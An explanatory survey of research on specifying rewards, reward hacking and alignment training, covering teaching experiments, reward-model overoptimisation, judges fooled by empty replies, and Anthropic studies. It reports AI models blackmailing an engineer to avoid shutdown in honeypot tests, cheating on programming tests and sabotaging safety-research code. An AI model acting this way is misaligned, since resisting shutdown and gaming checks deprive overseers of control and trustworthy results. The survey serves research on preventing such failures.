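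Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a rule that was too simple. Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and everything else is bad. This is the same ambiguity that arises in inverse reinforcement learning, except that here a person makes the inference. The evidence for this tendency is fairly weak, though (p = 0.045), and some teachers may have simplified the rule on purpose to help their partner score.

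### When teacher and learner see different things

Sumers and colleagues suspected that chat did well because teachers could name colours and shapes. They tested this in a second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, by hiding those features from some teachers. These teachers saw only which objects were good and where they were. In chat they wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which identifies two objects on one screen but doesn't help on the next, where the objects are in different places. They typed more than the teachers who could see the features but conveyed less. On the intermediate rules, they lost chat's advantage over demonstration. Even on the easiest rules, their learners collected fewer points over the ten rounds than learners who watched demonstrations.

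Hiding the features hardly affected the demonstrators. Most of them taught by playing as well as they could, and 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations earned the highest possible score on that screen. A teacher can do this by knowing which objects are good, without knowing what they look like to the learner, so the learner has to do the inference. On the intermediate rules, demonstrators rated the game as easy, while their learners rated it as hard.

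An earlier paper, *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), used a similar game in which objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, triangles were worth nothing and squares lost points, and colour determined how many points were gained or lost. Some people played alone, as a baseline for measuring how much the teaching helped.

| Condition | Mean final score |
|---|---|
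| Chat, teacher sees colours, shapes and values | 100 |
| Chat, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees colours, shapes and values | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| No teacher, but the player sees the values | 168 |

Learners with a chat teacher scored about as well as those taught by demonstration when there was a shared view, but no better than people with no teacher when there wasn't.

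Both experiments point to the same explanation. A word refers to a category, and the listener can apply the word to new cases only if she has the same category. "Pink" covers every pink object on every future screen, provided that both people can see pink. Kwon and colleagues met this condition when they explained to GPT-3 why a player would reject an offer, since any language model has the category "unfair offer".

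An instruction can fail to convey what a person meant if the person and the model understand the same word differently. For example, if the owner in Hungry Thirsty writes "keep it fed" and the model takes "fed" in its everyday sense, which isn't what the owner meant, neither has any reason to notice the misunderstanding.

The experiments leave several questions open. Messages went one way, so a learner could not ask what "top left" referred to, and the rules were purely logical combinations of visible features. As Sumers and colleagues point out, teachers of music, dance and sport rely heavily on demonstration, even though those fields have large vocabularies. A behaviour clone also does not infer a rule from demonstrations, so it may need many more of them than a person does.

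### Networks that start without a language

One way to test the explanation is to remove the shared concepts. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, trained pairs of neural networks that started with no shared code. The teacher network received the value of each colour and shape, and could send either a string of up to ten arbitrary symbols or two worked examples, each with three objects and the best choice among them. The student then had to pick the best of three new objects.

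With three colours and three shapes, there are 36 ways to assign the values. Examples worked better than symbols on assignments left out of training, because the symbols had overfitted to the 29 or so assignments used in training. With six colours and six shapes, there are 518,400 assignments. Pairs of networks that used examples did much worse at this size than with three colours and three shapes, while pairs that used symbols did only slightly worse.

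So the advantage of language on complex material doesn't depend on English, or on anything else the two sides know in advance. But the networks had 128,000 games together in which to develop common categories, and a person who types one sentence to a robot has no such practice. She depends on what the language model learned from other people's text, which includes a lot about kitchens but little about the internal variables of a particular simulator.

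The invented messages that the researchers examined were also imprecise. They indicated which colours and shapes were worth more than others, but not by how much.

### What to do now and what is valuable

Some sentences convey much more than others to a learner that has to act alone. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *instructions*, which name an action, from *descriptions*, which give the value of a feature. In the paper's example, a guide advising tourists on picking mushrooms could give the instruction "Take the spotted red one" or the description "Spotted mushrooms are worth +1".

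Which is better depends on how long the tourist will go on picking without further advice. If she visits $H$ patches, and the guide can see only the first, the average value of a remark is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}$$

where $U_{\text{now}}$ is the reward she can expect at the first patch after hearing the remark, and $U_{\text{later}}$ is the reward she can expect at an unknown one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction is worth 2 now and 0.2 later, because the spotted red mushroom seldom turns up again, and the description is worth 1.5 now and 0.8 later. For a single patch the instruction wins by 2 to 1.5. For two patches the description is slightly ahead, at 1.15 to 1.1, and for four it wins by 0.98 to 0.65.

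Ninety-nine people played the guide and gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They mostly chose instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit, and descriptions when she had two or four. All but three used both. So people adjust their advice to how independently the listener will act, and the listener can use this. A program that took the advice literally earned 0.79 per choice at later patches. One that also inferred what the guide valued and how far ahead the guide was thinking earned 0.94. Programs that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91, so a wrong guess about how far ahead the guide was thinking reduced the gain.

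A reinforcement learner usually acts for a long time without advice, which favours descriptions over instructions. In Hungry Thirsty, the instruction "go to the water" is right on some steps but disastrous as a general policy, whereas the description "drinking matters only because it lets the animal eat" holds on all 200 steps. The experiment can't show whether people would express themselves as usefully in free text, because participants picked their remarks from menus and the programs were given each remark's exact meaning.

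### Goals and reward tables

Written rewards have a reputation for being too hard for most people, and the errors that Booth and colleagues found among experts seem to support this. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared them with goals, which look much easier to specify. Non-experts watched a video of a robot, such as one that picks up a suitcase and drops it off elsewhere, and had to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour, both as a goal and as a reward. For a goal, they selected from a list the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table with points for taking an action while some fact was true, for example 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

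These goals were lists of facts, not free text, so the study compares two formal languages and gives only indirect evidence about what people can convey in a sentence.

| Study | People and tasks | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 people, 3 tasks each | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also show which facts become false | 5 people, 3 tasks each | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Points for facts alone, without actions | 15 people, 1 task | 66.7% | 66.7% |

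In the main study by Rani and colleagues, people got 21 of 45 rewards right but only 8 of 45 goals, although the researchers had expected goals to do better. The most common mistake was to include facts that are true during the task but not at the end. For example, the robot holds the suitcase for most of the video and then puts it down, so a goal that requires the robot to be holding the suitcase and the suitcase to be in its new place is impossible to achieve. Participants were describing the steps of the task in a format that can express only the result. A reward table can also include steps, by giving points for holding the suitcase on the way.

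The scoring favoured rewards too. A reward that allowed the right behaviour along with others counted as correct, but a goal that left something out counted as wrong. Without the four rewards that also allowed other behaviours, the score for rewards falls to 17 of 45, or 38%, which is still twice the score for goals. In a follow-up with only five people, the videos pointed out which facts had stopped being true, and the difference between rewards and goals shrank to one answer out of 15.

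Participants still strongly preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to specify, and specifying one took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward. Mental demand was 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. Comfort with a format is evidently a poor guide to whether people get it right. In a separate group of 15, people matched finished specifications to videos well in both formats, with 93% accuracy for goals and 91% for rewards.

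These results do not show that laypeople write better rewards than the experts in the Hungry Thirsty grid. The laypeople's tasks were simple, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no chance events. The robot also could not get stuck in a loop, so rewarding an intermediate step did no harm, whereas in Hungry Thirsty it keeps the learner at the water forever.

### Writing the reward or judging comparisons

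EARS, short for Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification, has a language model judge comparisons instead of writing the reward, and does so without running the environment at all. It works as follows:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro plays two parts, someone with a stake in the outcome and an interviewer. Their exchange produces a list of objectives, discards any that the available data cannot measure, and turns each of the rest into a small program that measures it.
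2. Gemini estimates the lowest and highest total that each measure could reach in an episode.
3. The system makes up pairs of episodes. Each one is only a list of totals within those ranges, and the two differ in at most two totals. It picks a pair on which the weights that are still plausible disagree.
4. A judge says which episode is better. The system updates the weights and returns to step 3.

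The final reward is a weighted sum of the measures. The judge's choices between pairs of imagined epidemics narrow down the weights, so she never has to state them. Suppose one epidemic has 30 more days of strict lockdown and the other has two more critical cases. If the judge prefers the longer lockdown, she considers a critical case worse than 15 days of lockdown. If she also prefers two more cases to 50 more days, she considers a case less bad than 25 days. Further pairs can narrow this range.

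EARS was tested on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling automated cars on a motorway. Each task had two "true" rewards, representing what two different people might want. A language model wrote two descriptions of each reward from its code, an ordinary one of the kind a careful person might produce and a very detailed one that included exchange rates. Gemini judged the pairs with one of these descriptions in its prompt. For comparison, a language model wrote a reward directly from the same text. The score was the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the resulting reward and the true one, where 1 is full agreement.

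| Task and what the true reward contains | Model writes the reward | Model judges comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown: illness, strictness, frequent changes, tightening while infections are low | about 0 | 0.32 |
| Lockdown: illness, strictness, frequent changes | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: glucose risk, amount of insulin | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of insulin, cost of emergency care | 0.84 | 0.95 |
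| Traffic: speed, gaps between cars, smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

These figures are for the very detailed description. Both insulin rewards also include an enormous penalty for the patient's death. When a model wrote the reward, the detailed description often did little or no better than no description. On the first insulin reward, the coefficient was 0.16 without a description, 0.27 with the ordinary one and 0.21 with the detailed one. On the first lockdown reward, it was about zero both without a description and with the detailed one. Judging comparisons usually gave a better result from the same text. With the ordinary description of the first insulin reward, the coefficient was 0.85 for judging comparisons and 0.27 for writing the reward. The clearest exception was the first traffic reward, where the ordinary description gave about zero for judging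 comparisons and 0.27 for writing the reward.

The averages come from three runs each, and some of the differences between them are within the noise. No people took part, so it is unknown whether people could judge episodes that consist of a few totals and might be physically impossible. The test evaluated only the rankings and did not train a policy on any of the rewards. Judging also takes many more calls to the language model, with three votes on every pair.

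### Exchange rates in words

Natural language seems to convey trade-offs between quantities less well than rules about colours and shapes. Most people can say that a patient's blood sugar matters more than saving insulin, but few could put a number on how much more, as a reward function requires.

But the detailed descriptions did contain numbers. The one for the first insulin reward gave one unit of glucose risk the same weight as one unit of insulin, though it described the risk only as a transformation that penalises distance from the target range. In the true formula, the risk is lowest at a reading of about 139 milligrams per decilitre, and a reading of 70 is penalised as much as 2.5 units of insulin. Readers could not work that out from the text, so they could not use the stated weights to compare a glucose reading with a dose of insulin.

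The first lockdown reward has a similar gap. It penalises tightening the rules while less than 0.5% of the population is infected, critically ill or dead, but the description specified only that infections should be very low. This term can dominate the total, because at zero infections the penalty for one step of tightening equals that for 100 steps under the strictest rules. If a model used 1% as the threshold for "very low" and otherwise copied the formula, its penalty at 0.4% would be nine times the original.

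Words conveyed the second insulin reward well. In its detailed description, a unit of insulin was penalized about 2.5 times as heavily as one step of low blood sugar. Both quantities have standard meanings, since doctors usually call a reading below 70 low, and the true reward uses the same threshold. The reward that a model wrote from this description scored 0.84. Words seem able to convey the relative weight of two quantities when writer and reader measure both in the same way, which makes the trouble with trade-offs partly another case of missing shared concepts. This interpretation rests on six rewards, not a controlled test. In each task the second reward is also the simpler of the two, and the second lockdown reward scored only 0.58 although its description used fairly plain units.

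The 2020 experiment with coloured shapes is a stronger exception to the idea that words are bad at quantities. Chat teachers with a shared view could write that one pink circle was worth two white ones, and only their learners gave pink circles about the right extra weight. Demonstrators' learners understood that circles were good but missed the finer differences. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 each and one was worth 2. Both players knew what points were, so this case also fits the explanation. But many chat teachers mentioned the most valuable objects at once and said only much later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

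Having a model judge comparisons can make up for some vagueness, because it may correctly rank a reading of 50 as worse than a slightly larger dose even if it can't write the formula for risk. But it can't supply a threshold that nobody mentioned. EARS scored 0.73 on the first lockdown reward when the judgements came from the true reward, compared with 0.32 when Gemini judged from the detailed description. The measures could therefore express most of what mattered, and much of the loss probably occurred between the description and the judgements.

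Demonstrations can also show how much of one quantity a person would give up for another, but only if the situation forces a choice between them. A teacher with time to collect every circle in a corner never has to show which one she would give up. EARS makes up pairs of episodes that force such a choice, while someone recording demonstrations has to wait for one or think to arrange it.

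## How each route holds up under optimisation and in new situations

A reward can rank recorded episodes correctly and still fail when a learner trains on it, because the learner explores behaviour that the recorded episodes don't include. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, scored the rewards from EARS on 500 episodes, all recorded while a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained on an EARS reward might produce quite different episodes, where that reward no longer matches the true one.

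### Flawed rewards and stronger learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of what more capable learners do with flawed written rewards. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained learners on each, and scored the results with a separate true reward. They repeated the training with larger neural networks, up to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

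| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Penalty for accelerating too small | No | No |
| Pandemic rules | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
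| Pandemic rules | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |

In the first traffic task, the learner controls some of the cars joining a highway and is rewarded for average speed, as a proxy for commute time. This worked with small networks, which slowed the cars a little and merged them, but larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. In an invented example, 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 slow to 27 metres a second. If it stops, the other 19 continue at 30, and the average over all 20 is 28.5. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

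The small networks had not learned this behaviour, so testing them would not have warned the designer. Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so a high correlation is little protection.

Greater skill does not always make a flawed reward more harmful. In four of the nine cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward, and with the shooting penalty in Riverraid they raised it, because a pilot who steers well survives longer and passes more checkpoints. Training time is another kind of capability, and with the other Riverraid reward, training for more steps lowered the true reward after an initial rise. These networks were tiny by current standards, and the experiments are better evidence that sudden drops can happen than of how often they do.

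### The rise and fall of a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges because asking people at every stage would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels for pairs of answers, then trained a language model to maximise a smaller model's score. That score kept rising during training, while the large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose and then fell.

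They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the true reward gained by reinforcement learning approximately followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the first steps of training help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model, and a larger reward model gives a higher peak. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the derivative is zero, and falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The formula therefore implies that training about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point loses the entire gain, whatever the values of the constants.

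*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple model of the cause. It splits a learned reward into the true quality of an answer, $q$, and a spurious feature, $s$, that the preference data happened to favour:

$$r = c\,q + (1-c)\,s$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, is how well the reward matches true quality. Suppose developers train on this reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A small $\lambda$ means strong optimisation.

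An example with made-up numbers shows how this can produce a rise and a fall. A model answers medical questions, and 90% of its answers are ordinary ($q = 0.5$), 9.9% are excellent ($q = 1$), and 0.1% cite impressive studies that don't exist ($q = 0$). The spurious feature is 1 for answers that cite invented studies and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is 0.4. The reward is therefore 0.2 for an ordinary answer, 0.4 for an excellent one and 0.6 for one that cites invented studies.

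| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Answers with invented studies | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 32% | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 89% | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Light training mostly replaces ordinary answers with excellent ones, because excellent answers are initially more common than the answers that the reward overrates. Strong training makes those rare, overrated answers more frequent. The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose the worst policy.

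Testing the reward model more carefully before training might not help. At that stage, only about one pair of answers in 500 contains an invented study, so a reward model that misjudged every such pair could still be right 99.8% of the time. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given source of training data, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, a reward model that accurate can still lead to a very bad policy with some realistic sources of data. Penalties for moving away from the starting model do not remove the problem in general.

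In both results, the reward model stays fixed while the learner changes. Christiano and colleagues addressed this weakness by continuing to collect judgements on the learner's latest behaviour. By the fourth row of the table, a third of the answers cite invented studies, which a person who checks references would soon notice. Their method needs more labels in every round, from judges who can recognise the fault.

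### Judges and rubrics under pressure

A language-model judge can read a criterion such as "cites only real studies", so in principle it can penalise faults that no labelled pair contained, but learners exploit judges as well. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. These judges often accepted a reply that contained only a colon, or only an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution following. In one training run, the learner ended up producing little except such replies. Adding these empty openings to the judge's training data, labelled as wrong, fixed most of this particular fault.

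Rubrics should be harder to satisfy with an empty phrase, because the judge checks one specific criterion at a time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the same small language model with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three frontier models check the results against the same rubrics. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used.

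Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the learner had just started to get credit. They counted the share, by rubric weight, that all three frontier models rejected:

| Domain and judge | Newly credited criteria that all three models rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
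| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the criteria newly credited to the learner were credited wrongly. This count is conservative because a single dissenting model was enough to exclude a criterion. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. A larger learner showed the same pattern.

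Most often, the judge gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. In other cases, it inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that was on topic but missed the required point. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

Even a perfect judge can enforce only what the rubric contains. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong judge, frontier models given the rubric preferred the trained model, but those without it preferred the model from before training. Answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the criteria had positive weights, and most rewarded an answer for including something, so a learner could gain by adding material and often lost nothing when some of it was false. The evidence linking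 these criteria to worse answers is correlational, but the incentive follows directly from the formula. A driving reward that counts progress but penalises crashes too little has the same kind of flaw.

### How a learner finds a judge's weakness

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to see how a learner discovers any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases themselves. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added half a point whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained a small model on the sum of the two scores. In six of eight runs, the total score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

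Learners began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the learner was exploiting the favoured words by step 116, the format by step 301 and self-praise by step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute this order to the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. In those steps, answers that contained the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, so training that reinforced good answers also reinforced the words. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers, so the learner took longer to start exploiting it. The biases that a learner exploits first may therefore be those that most resemble signs of quality, which are also the hardest for a developer to notice.

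On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It reached only 44.4 with the bonus for favoured words, and fell to 36.1, below its starting score, with the bonus for self-praise. Half a point is a large bonus, so the experiment shows how exploitation develops when a reward has a flaw to exploit, but not how common exploitation is.

Researchers have started to build defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the learner never trains on the same list for long. Answers to the same question are still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stronger judge rated the resulting answers higher on questions unlike those in training. Dropping criteria at random seems unlikely to help against a bias such as self-praise if it affects the judge's scores on every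 criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins, and notes that most other defences act only after it has started.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated the probability it assigned to those same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs it closely tracked the frontier models' scores, and with the weak judge it stopped rising partway through training, while the training reward was still increasing. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, though it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

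### What imitation avoids and what it gives up

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to match a demonstrator's actions rather than to maximise a reward. The loss is lowest when the policy gives each action the same probability as the demonstrator did, so behaviour that no demonstrator showed does not reduce it. In the Hungry Thirsty world, if the demonstrator walks between food and water, training does not favour staying at the water to drink, even if a flawed reward function would reward it. Further training brings the policy closer to the recordings and may overfit it to their details, but it does not search for loopholes.

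The penalty for moving away from the starting model provides some of this protection, because that model was trained mostly by imitation. A very heavy penalty keeps the learner where it started, as in the first row of the table about invented studies. A lighter penalty lets it improve on the demonstrators but also exploit the reward. In the example, raising true quality from 0.55 to 0.70 required accepting 32 times as many invented studies.

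A clone does not get that improvement. If the demonstrator leaves the food after eight bites when she could have had ten, the clone will too, and its own errors can lead it into states she never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning can do better than the demonstrator, but the learner is again optimising a reward that may be wrong.

Imitation also does not control what a learner learns from its examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to give harmful advice and to lie on subjects unrelated to code, though nobody had rewarded them for doing so. The models had evidently learned something broader from the examples than how to write a faulty program. Such unintended lessons matter just as much when the examples are good.

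### What carried over at Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why*, deliberately tried to teach a broad lesson. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes behaved very badly in honeypots, fictional tests that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it can use to blackmail him. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

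Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on similar situations. They generated tens of thousands of new honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, but supervised training on these reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated the answers again with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instructions before training. The model's actions were the same, but its answers now explained the ethical reasons for them, and training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

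In a very different set of examples, a user describes a dilemma in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve something reasonable. The model gives thoughtful advice but has no goal of its own to protect and no decision to make. Three million tokens of these examples brought the honeypot rate to about 1%, a result that had taken 85 million tokens of honeypots. Much of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit a relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

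More importantly, in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, training on honeypots did not improve the model's overall score for misaligned behaviour with either amount of data, whereas the model trained on advice scored best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, likewise almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so training on honeypots had made the tests less informative.

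The third kind of material consisted of documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves admirably, with no user and no answer. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on these using the ordinary objective of predicting the next fragment of text. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but a large, carefully made collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate differs because this was a separate experiment with a different measure, so the figures do not show that documents work less well than advice.

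| Material | Demonstration or description | How close to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots in which the model behaves well | Demonstration | Very close |
| The same, with reasons | Demonstration that includes an explanation | Very close |
| Advice to a user with a dilemma | Demonstration of advising, with reasons | Far |
| Documents about the constitution | Description | Far |
| Stories about an AI | Description of a character's actions and reasons | Far |

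The advice contains ethical principles, but it counts as a demonstration because the model learns it by copying recorded answers. The stories are harder to classify. Like demonstrations, they show someone acting well, but they are told in the third person and include the character's thoughts. The result therefore cannot be attributed to descriptions working better than demonstrations, because the most effective material for its size was a set of demonstrations written with the help of the constitution.

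Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether later training would undo the effect. They ran reinforcement learning for harmlessness on four versions of a smaller model, and the versions that had started with constitutional documents kept their advantage to the end. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to the reinforcement learning conversations about harmful requests. Honeypot behaviour improved slightly but significantly faster, even though the tools were useless for the task and the users' messages stayed the same.

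### Evidence that training stays narrow

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and has recently spent much of its effort finding the causes of real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

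The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues report that some training materials carry over to new situations but the most obvious one does not, and they warn that a rate of zero on their honeypots does not guarantee the same result elsewhere. They also found a trace of the narrowness that Lindsey describes. After training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, as if it had learned facts about a character without fully taking on the role. This gap remained in Opus 4.5. Lindsey's remark also covers training in general, while *Teaching Claude Why* selects the methods that worked best on a handful of measures. Lindsey's account is therefore the better guide to what a developer should expect from a method nobody has tested on unfamiliar cases.

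Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. Another Anthropic study had looked at that problem six months earlier.

### One reward, two lessons

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks from the company's real training, choosing tasks whose tests a program could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that no test had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research.

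MacDiarmid and colleagues addressed this by adding a statement to the training prompts that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The tests and rewards stayed the same, and the model still cheated. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

A likely explanation is that the reward alone didn't determine what the model learned. If a person asks for working code and the model is rewarded for cheating, training reinforces betraying the request. If the prompt allows cheating, the same action earns the same reward but follows the request, so the model is less likely to become an assistant that deceives people. Even when a program computes a written reward function exactly, the wording of the prompt can therefore determine how the model behaves in new situations.

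Dubiński and colleagues then tested what misbehaviour remains after inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so in the prompt. The model seemed fine without that instruction, but with it, the model gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they were its own. In a similar experiment with another model, training on written reasoning as well as answers cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning in production uses the model's own answers and reasoning, so it may leave less misbehaviour than these supervised experiments did, but it probably still leaves some.

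The same study shows that mixing harmless training data with bad data can hide misalignment from standard tests. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked it to put its answer into a code template. The model had learned from the harmless conversations to behave well in similar contexts, and the standard tests covered only those contexts.

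### Route or breadth?

The experiments at Anthropic changed several things at once, so it is too early to credit their successes to natural language. The advice differed from the plain honeypot transcripts in subject, length and reasoning, and the documents differed from both in form as well.

Two comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why* come close to isolating a cause. The first compared honeypot transcripts with and without reasons. Both sets used the same route and the same kind of situation, but adding reasons cut the rate from 15% to 3%, so the reasons mattered whatever the route. In the second, Kutasov and colleagues turned documents about Claude's values into conversations with the same content. Models trained on the documents were clearly better at recalling facts about the constitution but only slightly better at open-ended questions about how to behave, so the form of the training data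 seems to affect a model's knowledge more than its behaviour.

There is also evidence that breadth helps when the training signal is a reward. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026) ("OpenAI's new paper"), OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic dilemmas from 12 fields, such as medicine, education and law, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. A comparison model was trained on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, report that OpenAI's method broadly improved results on several alignment benchmarks. They reproduced the improvement on one open model, including in fields left out of training, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room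 to improve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents optimised directly for public benchmarks. Direct optimisation had worked badly with the honeypots, but here the best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search and in audits over several turns of conversation. One difference is that each method had to do well on several benchmarks at once. This breadth may explain the better result, although the agents also tried many more methods than Kutasov and colleagues had for their honeypots.

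Variety in the training data is not enough on its own, since the 10% of harmless conversation in Dubiński and colleagues' mixture added variety but only hid the problem. The good behaviour itself may need to appear in varied settings, including ones that resemble the bad examples.

An experiment to separate the explanations would start from one list of situations, each with an agreed right action and the reason for it. Researchers would write each item as a recorded answer, a passage in a document and a rubric for a judge, so that all three routes had the same content. They would then train copies of one model on each form, using either 1,000 situations of one kind or 1,000 spread over 50 kinds, with and without the reasons. Each of these 12 conditions would need several runs, because chance differences between runs can be large.

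| Result on unfamiliar situations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Varied sets do better by every route, and the routes differ little | Breadth |
| One route does better with both narrow and varied sets | Route |
| Variety helps with documents but not with recorded answers | The two interact |
| Sets with reasons do better everywhere | The reasons |

The tests would have to include prompts both like and unlike the training material, or a model that behaves well only in familiar settings could pass. The rubric runs should also continue well past the point where training normally stops, with a separate judge, since a route that generalises well at first may fail under further optimisation. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which could help explain the results of those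 runs.

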